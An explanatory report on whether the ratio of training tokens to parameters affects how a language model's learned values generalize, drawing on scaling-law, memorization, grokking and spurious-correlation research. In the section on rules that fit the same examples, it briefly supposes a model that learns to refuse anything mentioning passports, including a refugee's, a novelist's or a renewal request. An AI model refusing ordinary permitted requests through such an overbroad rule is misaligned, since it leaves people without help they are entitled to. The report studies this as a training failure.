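# Does the Ratio of Parameters to Training Data Change How Learned Values Generalize?

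## What is the parameter-to-data ratio, and how could its effect on values be measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it predicts, and current models have from about a billion to a trillion or more. The model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, it reads trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token a little better. Developers often mix selected data into the last part of pretraining, which they call mid-training. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well.

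Tokens per parameter is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a ratio of 20. The lower the ratio, the more parameters the model has relative to its training data.

Developers have raised this ratio a lot since 2022 to cut costs, but it could also affect a model's values. The number of parameters limits a model's capacity, which is the amount of information, in bits, that it can store about its training data. A small model trained on a lot of data therefore has to compress it, while a large model trained on little data can store more of its examples unchanged. Compression might lead a model to learn general principles, and spare capacity might lead it to memorize individual cases. But spare capacity might equally help it learn subtler values. No published study appears to have varied the ratio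 on its own and then measured a model's values, so the evidence has to come from related work.

Both the parameter count and the token count depend on how they are measured. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, lists its 7B model at 6.9 billion parameters without the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and at 9.0 billion with them. The model's 22 trillion pretraining tokens therefore come to either 3,167 or 2,445 per parameter. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a smaller vocabulary than the other five, so it needs more tokens for the same text. A token also counts every time the model reads it, so repeating text raises the number of tokens per parameter without adding new data. These ambiguities are small compared with the differences in the ratio that might matter for values, which are tenfold or more.

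### The compute-optimal ratio, and why developers left it

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind asked how best to spend a fixed amount of training computation. A developer can pay for a bigger model or for more reading, and the two compete, because training takes about

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text held back from training:

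L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by training on too few tokens. The compute-optimal split minimizes L for a fixed 6ND. It came to about 20 tokens per parameter, with both quantities growing in proportion as the budget grows. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the group trained using this split, outperformed larger models.

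The constants that Hoffmann's group published were inaccurate. They implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the group had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and their refit gives about 20 again. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the reported parameter counts also disagree with the described architectures by up to 15.2%, but this barely changes the optimum.

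Still, the ratio of 20 is specific to particular data and training recipes. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) analysed two newer collections of training runs. In one, the best ratio falls as computation grows, while in the other, according to their formula, it rises.

For questions about the ratio itself, a rearranged version of the formula is handier. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, write M for D/N, assume that the two exponents are equal, and get

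L = E + (P·M^c + Q/M^c) / C^c

where P, Q and c are constants and c is half the old exponent. For a given amount of computation C, the bracket is smallest at the compute-optimal ratio and grows on either side of it. Overtraining means choosing M above that point. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with ratios from 5 to 640, and a formula fitted to small runs predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 tokens per parameter, a run that took 300 times as much computation as the fit. So nothing abrupt happens to prediction error as a model passes the optimum. It just gets less improvement for the money.

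Developers accept that because training is only part of the computation a model requires. Each use also takes computation in proportion to the model's parameters, so a small model trained on far more data than the optimum can require less computation over its lifetime than a larger one. Meta's Llama 3-8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for this reason, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The argument is stronger now that users often have a model produce many attempts at one problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts both the computation those attempts require and the gains from them. When both are included, the best ratio moves into the range that counts as overtraining under the 2022 rule.

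The table shows how much the ratio has changed. It gives one ratio for total parameters and one for active parameters because many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiled the figures up to Kimi K2. The 2026 rows are calculated from the parameter and token counts in the developers' reports: the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *K2-Horizon*.

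| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter (total) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 2022 | 0.38 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 18 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 484 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 43 | 1,308 |
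| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 | 82 | 2,813 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 15.1 | 40 | 640 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 22 | 683 | 683 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 22 | 3,167 | 3,167 |

The K2-Horizon rows leave out the token-conversion tables and about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training. The DeepSeek row leaves out 196 billion parameters of a separate lookup memory, which would lower 82 to 60, and assumes the 16 billion parameters that are active while the model writes. (Only 8 billion are active while it reads a prompt.)

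Whether training data per parameter has risen, and so whether "models are now heavily overtrained," depends on whether one counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, reaching about 20 times Chinchilla's figure by August 2025. But *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and by total count the model has slightly less training data per parameter than Chinchilla.

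Nobody knows whether total or active parameter count matters more for values. For ability, at least one comparison suggests that the total is the better guide. The K2-Horizon 36B-A4B model, which has 36 billion parameters but fewer than 5 billion active, nearly matches the 32B model, which has no inactive parameters, after training on the same data. However, the 36B-A4B model also has two architectural changes that the 32B model lacks.

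### What counts as a learned value

A learned value is a model's stable tendency to favour some outcomes or principles over others, inferred from its choices and answers. Because the tendency must be stable, a single kind answer doesn't show that a model values kindness. This definition leaves open whether the model feels or wants anything.

Researchers can measure such dispositions in roughly three ways. They can ask the model directly what it prefers, which takes little effort but may reveal only how the model talks about itself. They can give it a dilemma and see which side it chooses. Or they can observe how it behaves during a longer task in which nobody has mentioned values.

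*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research training programme, uses the second approach. Its test has 43,960 user requests, each of which puts two values in tension. The values come from a list of 265 that includes "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". Each request has a scale of sample responses for each of its two values, from strongly against the value to strongly for it. A second language model places the tested model's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position wins. A Bradley-Terry model, the statistical method behind many sports ratings, then scores every value so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. Researchers can use these scores to rank all 265 values and compare the rankings between models or between stages of one model's training.

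The same study found that refusals can seriously distort the results. For some values, the top response on the ladder is nearly always a refusal to help, so a model that refuses often will seem to hold all of those values strongly. Among twelve leading models, the rankings of the Claude models correlated strongly and positively with refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 correlated strongly and negatively. Rewriting the test so that refusals no longer arise weakened the pattern but did not remove it. A comparison across ratios would also face this problem. In addition, small models misread hard dilemmas more often than large ones do, and a misreading can look like a different value.

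Value generalization and value robustness are separate properties of a learned value. Value generalization is how a disposition learned from training examples carries over to situations unlike those examples. Suppose that developers train a model to admit uncertainty when it answers medical questions. If it then admits uncertainty about car repairs, the lesson has generalized, but if it only starts recommending doctors more often, a different lesson has generalized. Value robustness is how well the value survives unfamiliar situations and later training. In this example, it is whether the model still admits uncertainty when a user presses it for a firm answer, or after a month of further training on sales calls. A value may generalize widely but be easily lost, and a bad value may both generalize widely and be robust. The ratio could plausibly affect one property without affecting the other,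 so a study that measures only generalization provides little evidence about robustness.

### Isolating the ratio

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of the ratio, D/N, is that changing it requires changing the number of training tokens (D) or parameters (N), and each of those affects much else about a model. There are three practical designs for measuring the effect.

If a study fixes the number of training tokens and varies the parameters, the larger models have fewer tokens per parameter, and they are also more capable and cost more to train. If it instead fixes the parameters and varies the tokens, the models with more tokens per parameter are the more capable and costly ones. In either design, a change in values might come from ability alone. Comparing the two designs helps test that explanation, because the models with a high ratio of tokens to parameters are weaker in the first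 and stronger in the second. If values wore off faster at high ratios in both, ability would be a poor explanation.

Even then, model size and the amount of training data could have separate effects that add up. Researchers can test for this by training a grid of models that combines many sizes with many amounts of data. If the ratio is what matters, models with the same ratio should have similar values even if they differ in size.

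The third design compares models of equal loss. The refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues shows what this involves:

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.974. A model with 20 billion parameters can reach the same predicted loss if it is trained on 16.2 trillion tokens. The first two rows below show these two models. The last two rows show a stricter pair, matched on both loss and computation. Such a pair exists because, for a fixed amount of computation, loss rises on both sides of the compute-optimal ratio.

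| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 810 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 1.974 | 19.4 × 10^23 |
| 264 billion | 0.37 trillion | 1.4 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 1.991 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 20 billion | 4.9 trillion | 245 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.991 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

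The two models in the first pair have the same overall error, though their ratios differ fortyfold. The 70-billion-parameter model is limited about equally by parameters and data, while the smaller one is limited mainly by parameters, because it has been trained on nearly all the data it can use. If spare capacity affects how a model learns values, the effect should show in a pair like this. Training the small model takes 3.3 times as much computation. Using a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so the small model's savings in use make up the difference after about 14 trillion tokens, which a popular product could reach.

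More training data can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. Under the same formula, a model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters never reaches a loss of 1.974, no matter how much data it is trained on.

These figures are illustrative, and anyone planning an experiment should check them first. With the constants that Hoffmann's group first reported, the 20-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla after 5.3 trillion tokens instead of 16.2 trillion. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) explains that such formulas can be unreliable because very different constants can fit the same small runs almost equally well but give different predictions for larger ones. In one artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible gave estimates that differed by a factor of 74.6 for the computation needed to reach a given loss in a much larger run.

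The formula may also have the wrong form in the range that matters here. It treats the two penalties as independent, and Videau and colleagues found that on their newer data this produces errors of several percent where parameters and tokens are most out of balance. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power, k, which equals 1 in the old formula but is between 0.31 and 0.45 on their data. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k is about 0.77 and the correction helps little, so the worked example still has some value. But an error of 2% in a loss of 1.974 would exceed the overtrained model's data penalty. A careful study would train both models, measure their losses and adjust.

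Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal ability. For models trained on the same data, Gadre and colleagues could predict average error over 17 tasks from loss, but error on individual tasks remained hard to predict. Two models with the same loss may well interpret a moral dilemma differently, which is one more reason to test understanding alongside values.

The K2-Horizon release is closer to a ready-made experiment than most. Four of its models share one 22-trillion-token corpus and one pretraining recipe. Three of them use all their parameters for every token, and their ratios range from 683 to 5,828, so comparing them follows the fixed-token design. The team also published checkpoints from throughout training, which allow comparisons with parameters fixed. Early checkpoints are usually poor stand-ins for models that finished training on less data, because developers lower the learning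 rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of a run. In these four runs it stayed constant through pretraining, so the comparison is fairer than usual.

The K2-Horizon team adapted post-training to each model size, with different stages and different amounts of fine-tuning data, so a difference in values between the finished 7B and 32B models could come from these differences in post-training. Testing the ratio would require giving all the pretrained checkpoints the same post-training.

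"The same" is ambiguous, because post-training has its own ratio. Supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model, less than one per parameter, and 250 billion for the 7B model, or about 36 per parameter. If both models saw the same number of examples, their ratios at this stage would differ, and matching the ratios would require many more examples for the large model. The choice may matter a good deal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through its training and found that its ranking of values shifted most during instruction fine-tuning and the next step, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning made the model's values more safety-minded, and the next step partly undid that. If values form mostly during post-training, the pretraining ratio can affect them only by changing the network that post-training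 starts from.

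## When does a model memorize examples, and when does it learn a rule?

A model can fit its training examples either by storing them or by learning a rule that covers them. Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests for forged passports. It may store those requests, or it may learn a broader rule, such as not helping people deceive officials. Either way it refuses the training requests, so developers can tell which it learned only by trying a new request, such as one for a forged medical certificate. To test whether limited capacity pushes a model towards learning a rule, researchers have mostly used random text and arithmetic, where they can tell a stored example from a learned rule.

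### How much a model can store

A model that predicts a sentence well has not necessarily stored it, because it may know the language well enough to guess. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by counting bits. A language model can serve as a compression program: if it gives a text the probability p, one can write the text down in −log2 p bits with its help. Morris's group compares the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns of that kind of text. Unintended memorization is what the trained model saves on top of that:

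unintended memorization = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, trained model)

Here H is the number of bits needed to write down the text x with the help of the models listed after the bar. The rest of the trained model's information about the text counts as generalization, meaning information about the process that produced the data rather than about this particular dataset. Capacity is the most that a model of a given size can memorize from any dataset.

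Random text has no patterns to learn, so it can be used to measure how much a model can memorize. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries exactly 704 bits, and no other sequence helps to predict it. If a trained model can encode the sequence in fewer bits, it must have memorized some of it. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of random sequences until the number of stored bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their study covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but this estimate comes from models with at most 20 million. They used the largest models to test how well an outsider can tell whether a given text was in the training data.

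The group also trained models on real text. These models memorized until their capacity was full, and then unintended memorization fell as they began to generalize. The 2025 version of the paper called this change "grokking", a term for delayed generalization, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, doesn't use the word. A simple interpretation is that a model memorizes while it has spare capacity and learns rules once it has none. If so, a model with few parameters and a lot of data would generalize best.

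### Why a rule can cost less than a list

A network can learn a rule even when it has room to memorize every example, according to an older explanation of grokking. In grokking, a network first gets every training example right and nearly every new example wrong, then gets the new ones right too after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a difference in efficiency between memorizing the examples and learning the rule. Its main task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums and is tested on others.

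Two forces act on the network's parameters during training. Prediction error falls when the network gives the right answer a higher score, and higher scores usually require larger parameters. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, pushes them back down. Training therefore minimizes

prediction error + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of the penalty.

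Suppose the network contains two mechanisms, or circuits, that both answer the training sums correctly, one by storing each sum separately and the other by computing the answer. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small parameters. Even when every training answer is right, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. If the computing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to develop, the result is grokking, in which the network memorizes the answers quickly and the rule replaces them later.

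Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Every additional sum makes the storing circuit larger, whereas the computing circuit already handles it. The storing circuit is more efficient for a handful of examples, the two are equally efficient at some larger, critical dataset size, and the computing circuit is more efficient beyond it. To check this, the group trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorize, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the known algorithm for the task. The parameters needed for a given score grew with the dataset in the memorizing networks and stayed the same in the others.

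The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a subset of the examples smaller than the critical size. Storing the examples is then more efficient than using the rule, even though every remaining example still fits the rule. When the group tested this, test accuracy fell from excellent to near zero. The transition was sharp as the subset shrank, and the strength of the weight decay barely affected the size at which it happened. Close to the critical size, networks sometimes generalized only partly, as at least 6 of 200 trained from scratch did.

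If values behaved like this, continuing to train a model on a few examples that all agree with a general disposition could reduce that disposition to a set of memorized cases. The model's values would become less robust even though none of the data was bad. But the experiments used one-layer networks on arithmetic and similar tasks, and Varma and colleagues expect the pattern to be less clear-cut in realistic models. A language model must learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these differ widely in how large their weights must be and how quickly they are learned. The explanation is also incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, though more slowly.

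The theory also lacks a term for the number of parameters. It defines the threshold as a number of different examples, so it doesn't predict whether raising the ratio by training a bigger network on the same examples would change the threshold.

### Which comes first, memorizing or generalizing?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, did vary the number of parameters. They trained small two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of the possible pairs for training, and asked how large a network must be before it memorizes first and generalizes later. The natural guess is that this starts once the network has room for the whole training set. To test it they define the capacity fraction

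f = K/(CP)

K is the number of bits it would take to store the training answers if they were random, P is the number of parameters, and C is the capacity per parameter. At f = 1 the answers would just fit. C was only 0.785 bits per parameter when measured on the paper's own networks with the method of Morris and colleagues, so it varies with the architecture and the training recipe.

They then timed the two processes separately. The memorization time is how many passes over the data a network needs to learn an equally large set of random answers. The generalization time is how many it needs to answer unseen divisions correctly, with 99% accuracy as the threshold in both cases. Memorization time depended almost entirely on the capacity fraction:

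memorization time ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1 f)

A network needs about 37 passes to memorize its training data if the data would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data in fewer passes, because the data take up a smaller share of their capacity. Larger language models also need to see a sentence fewer times to memorize it, according to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026).

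For a fixed dataset, the outcome changes with the size of the network:

| Size of the network | Which process is faster | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Neither finishes | The network learns neither the training answers nor the rule |
| Small | Generalization | The network generalizes at once, without memorizing first |
| Large | Memorization | The network memorizes first and generalizes later |

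The step from "small" to "large" came well above the size at which the training set would just fit. For division modulo 107, the training answers amount to about 38,400 bits, which by the paper's formulas would fit into 49,000 parameters. With 137,000 parameters, 2.8 times as many, at least one of ten runs still generalized without any delay, but with 145,000 all ten memorized first.

Capacity only partly determines whether a network memorizes. A network that is too small can't memorize every example, and for several primes the smallest networks that solved the task were slightly too small to have stored all the answers. A network with enough capacity memorizes first only if memorizing is also faster than learning the rule. Across ten primes, the network size at which the two take equally long predicted almost perfectly the order of the sizes at which memorizing first appeared (a rank correlation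 of 0.988), although the actual sizes were about a third smaller than predicted.

Song and Ye extrapolated the two times to larger primes, which come with larger datasets. They predicted that no network of any size would consistently memorize first for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, with five exceptions between 173 and 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199. So with enough data, even networks with plenty of spare capacity often learned the rule without memorizing the examples first.

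The large networks that memorized first did generalize in the end, so spare capacity only delayed learning the rule. For language models, a delay could be as bad as a failure, because developers often fine-tune for only a few passes over the data and might stop before the model learns the rule. However, every network in the main experiment trained with heavy weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both discourage memorization. Song and Ye also found that the prediction needs recalibrating for each training recipe, so nobody can apply their numbers directly to a language model.

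### Recall and reasoning in language models

In one experiment on language models, memorization and reasoning responded differently when the ratio of parameters to training data changed. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific writing and code. Each layer had between 8 and 256 experts, which are small subnetworks, and each token passed through 2 to 16 of them. Adding experts without changing how many each token uses raises the ratio of total parameters to training tokens but barely changes the computation per token. This largely removes the difference in training compute that usually complicates comparisons between models trained on the same number of tokens.

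Extra experts add storage capacity. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarizes Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models with 32 experts had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, even though they used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how their models' accuracy changed as the number of training tokens per parameter fell. Accuracy kept rising on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and was lower at both higher and lower ratios. With 125 billion tokens, the peak corresponds to a model of about 6 billion parameters. Models with fewer tokens per parameter than this had a lower loss, meaning they predicted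 text better, but were worse at mathematics.

The group applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and, separately, had each model answer a problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised the scores, but the largest models still did worse than medium-sized ones. The reinforcement learning result matters for values because it shows that an effect of the pretraining ratio can survive at least a narrow kind of post-training.

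Several details weaken the result as evidence for a conflict between memorizing and reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts leaves each one with too little data, which would be a problem with sparse models rather than with spare capacity in general. Changing the learning rate or the initial parameters produced similar gaps between recall and reasoning. At the same ratio, models that used more experts per token were also better at mathematics, so the ratio was not the only factor. HellaSwag is also an odd test of memorization, because the paper lists it under commonsense reasoning as well.

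Values probably draw on both memorization and rule learning. Knowing that people in some country consider a question rude is a bit like recalling trivia, while working out whether a business plan would deceive its investors is more like solving a mathematics problem. A lower ratio might therefore help with the first and hurt the second, and a single score for "values" would hide the difference.

### How full is a model when it learns its values?

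The capacity fraction also links these small experiments to the ratio of a real language model. If each training token carries h bits that the model would have to store, then K equals h times the number of tokens D, and with N for the number of parameters

f = (h/C) · (D/N)

The capacity fraction is thus proportional to the number of tokens per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article on fine-tuning, says language-model datasets typically contain about 1 bit per token. At that rate, a model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter is full after 3.6 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, over five times what it could store.

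A model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The table compares this capacity with 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data and with two fine-tuning sets, assuming 500 tokens per conversation. The larger set is the same size as the dataset that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used to give small models an assistant's character and values.

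| Training data | Tokens | Information at 1 bit per token | Compared with the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 1.9 terabytes | 520 times as much |
| 300,000 conversations | 150 million | 19 megabytes | 0.5% |
| 6,000 conversations | 3 million | 0.4 megabytes | 0.01% |

In pretraining, the model can store only a small fraction of its training text. It does store some passages whole. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* notes that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book from the opening words of its first chapter. This is presumably because the web contains many copies and quotations of the book. But most of the text can affect the model only by contributing to some more general pattern. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the model could store every conversation word for word and have over 99% of its capacity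 left.

Several of the numbers are rough. One bit per token is probably too low for pretraining text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974 nats per token, or about 2.8 bits, so the model would be even fuller. For fine-tuning sets, one bit per token could be too high or too low. Thinking Machines Lab points out that such figures are an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize a dataset, and that learning what generalizes should take fewer. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a more direct measure, the number of bits of predictive information a model absorbs during fine-tuning.

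The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from small models trained from scratch on random tokens, and it may be too high for ordinary training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for facts a model has read 1,000 times, and 1 bit for facts it has read 100 times. Even so, a lower figure is unlikely to change the conclusion about fine-tuning. If each conversation has 2,000 tokens of 3 bits each, and the model can store only 1 bit per parameter, the 300,000 conversations would still take up less than a quarter of its capacity.

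There is some evidence that pretraining does not use up a model's capacity to memorize fine-tuning data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) pretrained a tiny model on about 90 tokens of Wikipedia text per parameter and then fine-tuned all of its parameters on random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, at least as much as models trained from scratch, though it may have made room by overwriting what it had learned from Wikipedia.

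Post-training data can exceed the available capacity in two cases. First, the dataset can be huge. At 1 bit per token, the fine-tuning data of the K2-Horizon 7B model come to about ten times its capacity, or less if some of the data repeat. Second, developers often train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Tan and colleagues estimate that a common type of adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has 40 million parameters and can hold about 80 million bits. The 6,000 conversations in the table would fit easily, but the 300,000 would not. Researchers could therefore vary the capacity available for value training by changing the size of the adapter, without pretraining a new model.

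A model can also have room to memorize without using it. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, with three passes over the data. They estimated that it could store about 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, while its accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%. The base model could already add most of the time, so there was little left to store. When they planted secret codes that no rule could predict in a different training set, the adapter stored most of them. It stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared four times. Longer codes needed more repetition. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

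The training method also mattered. With reinforcement learning, the adapter reached the same accuracy on additions but stored only about 57 bits specific to the examples. It stored none of the codes, because it rarely or never produced the right one and so received almost no reward.

These results suggest that a fine-tuned model mostly memorizes what it can't already predict. If pretraining has given it a good grasp of honesty, a few thousand examples of honest answers may take very little storage and just get it to use what it knows, but if the examples follow some idiosyncratic policy, it may have to store them one by one. In both cases, the model has room to memorize most sets of value examples, whatever its pretraining ratio. The ratio could still affect what the model understands when post-training starts, or how fast it memorizes. Under a proposal to train very large models on little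 data, models would also have spare room during pretraining.

### Many rules fit the same value examples

Division modulo 107 has one correct answer for each pair of numbers, so a network that answers unseen pairs correctly must have learned the rule or something equivalent to it. Examples of good behaviour can fit many different rules. A model that refuses requests for forged passports might have learned not to deceive officials, not to assist with crimes, not to embarrass the company that made it, or to refuse anything that mentions passports. It could learn any of these rules without memorizing the examples, but they would lead to different responses to a refugee who needs false papers to escape persecution, a novelist whose hero is a forger, and someone who just wants to renew a passport.

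A shortage of capacity would not favour the right rule. If the theory of Varma and colleagues carries over, training favours the rule that needs the smallest weights. If Song and Ye's does, the model first learns whichever rule it can learn fastest. Refusing anything that mentions passports could easily fit both descriptions. A model with spare capacity can also go wrong, by learning a crude shortcut and memorizing the exceptions, as some image classifiers do. Adding more requests for forged passports would not help at either ratio, because all four rules give the same answer to them. The training data would have to include the cases of the refugee, the novelist and the renewal.

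## Does spare capacity make a learned preference more faithful?

Value-training data often include a few cases that distinguish the intended rule from the alternatives, such as the novelist's request among the requests for forged passports. A model with spare capacity can memorize these cases and keep a cruder rule. Research on classifiers suggests that large models do this and learn worse rules as a result, but research on reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score answers, suggests that larger models learn better rules.

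### Keeping the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on two datasets where a model can use a shortcut to guess the label. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. A model that relies on the background or the person's gender does well on average but badly on rare groups, such as blond men. The researchers therefore measured worst-group error, the error rate on whichever group the model classifies least accurately.

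With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size. Reweighting the data, which counts each rare example more heavily so that all groups matter equally, helped small models but not large ones. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the models that were worst for the rare groups.

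In a simulation with 3,000 artificial examples, increasing model size did no harm when the researchers either replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equally large. It did harm only if the exceptions were rare enough and the shortcut was a clear enough signal compared with the intended feature.

A linear model shows why. Its inputs are the intended feature, the shortcut feature and a large number of noise features that differ from one example to the next. The model can memorize an example by putting weight on that example's own noise, which barely affects its other predictions. When there are many noise features, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest overall weights, ‖w‖². Sagawa and colleagues proved that

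using only the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · (number of exceptions)

using only the intended feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · (number of all examples)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ don't depend on the number of examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions. The intended feature is noisier, so a model that uses it has to memorize some fixed share of the whole dataset. If exceptions are rare, the shortcut therefore requires smaller weights. For one such case, with one exception in 2,001 examples, the group proved that a large enough model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model without the noise features gets less than a quarter wrong. The critical dataset size in the theory of Varma and colleagues comes from a similar comparison of what each solution has to store.

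This also explains why reweighting failed on large models. Once a model fits every example, counting some of them more heavily changes nothing, and in the linear case training reaches the same solution with or without the weights. Removing examples from the majority does change the solution, because a model that uses the intended feature then has less to memorize. With only 3.4% of the CelebA data, balanced across groups, a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, reached 25.6% and 11.3%. Removing data gave the large network even more parameters per example, yet it learned a better rule, so the mix of examples mattered more than the ratio.

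Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorization by training the same simple model with and without noise features. In both cases it learned the shortcut first. Without noise features it kept making mistakes on the exceptions, and these mistakes pushed it towards the intended feature until it classified new exceptions correctly. With noise features it memorized the exceptions and its training error fell to zero, so training stopped pushing it towards the intended feature. The researchers compare memorizing the exceptions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added epicycles for the planets that didn't fit.

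A large network can avoid this outcome if the training method changes. Bayat and colleagues adjusted the training on each example using predictions from a network that had not trained on it. These predictions reveal which examples a model can get right only by memorizing. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.2% to 90.5%.

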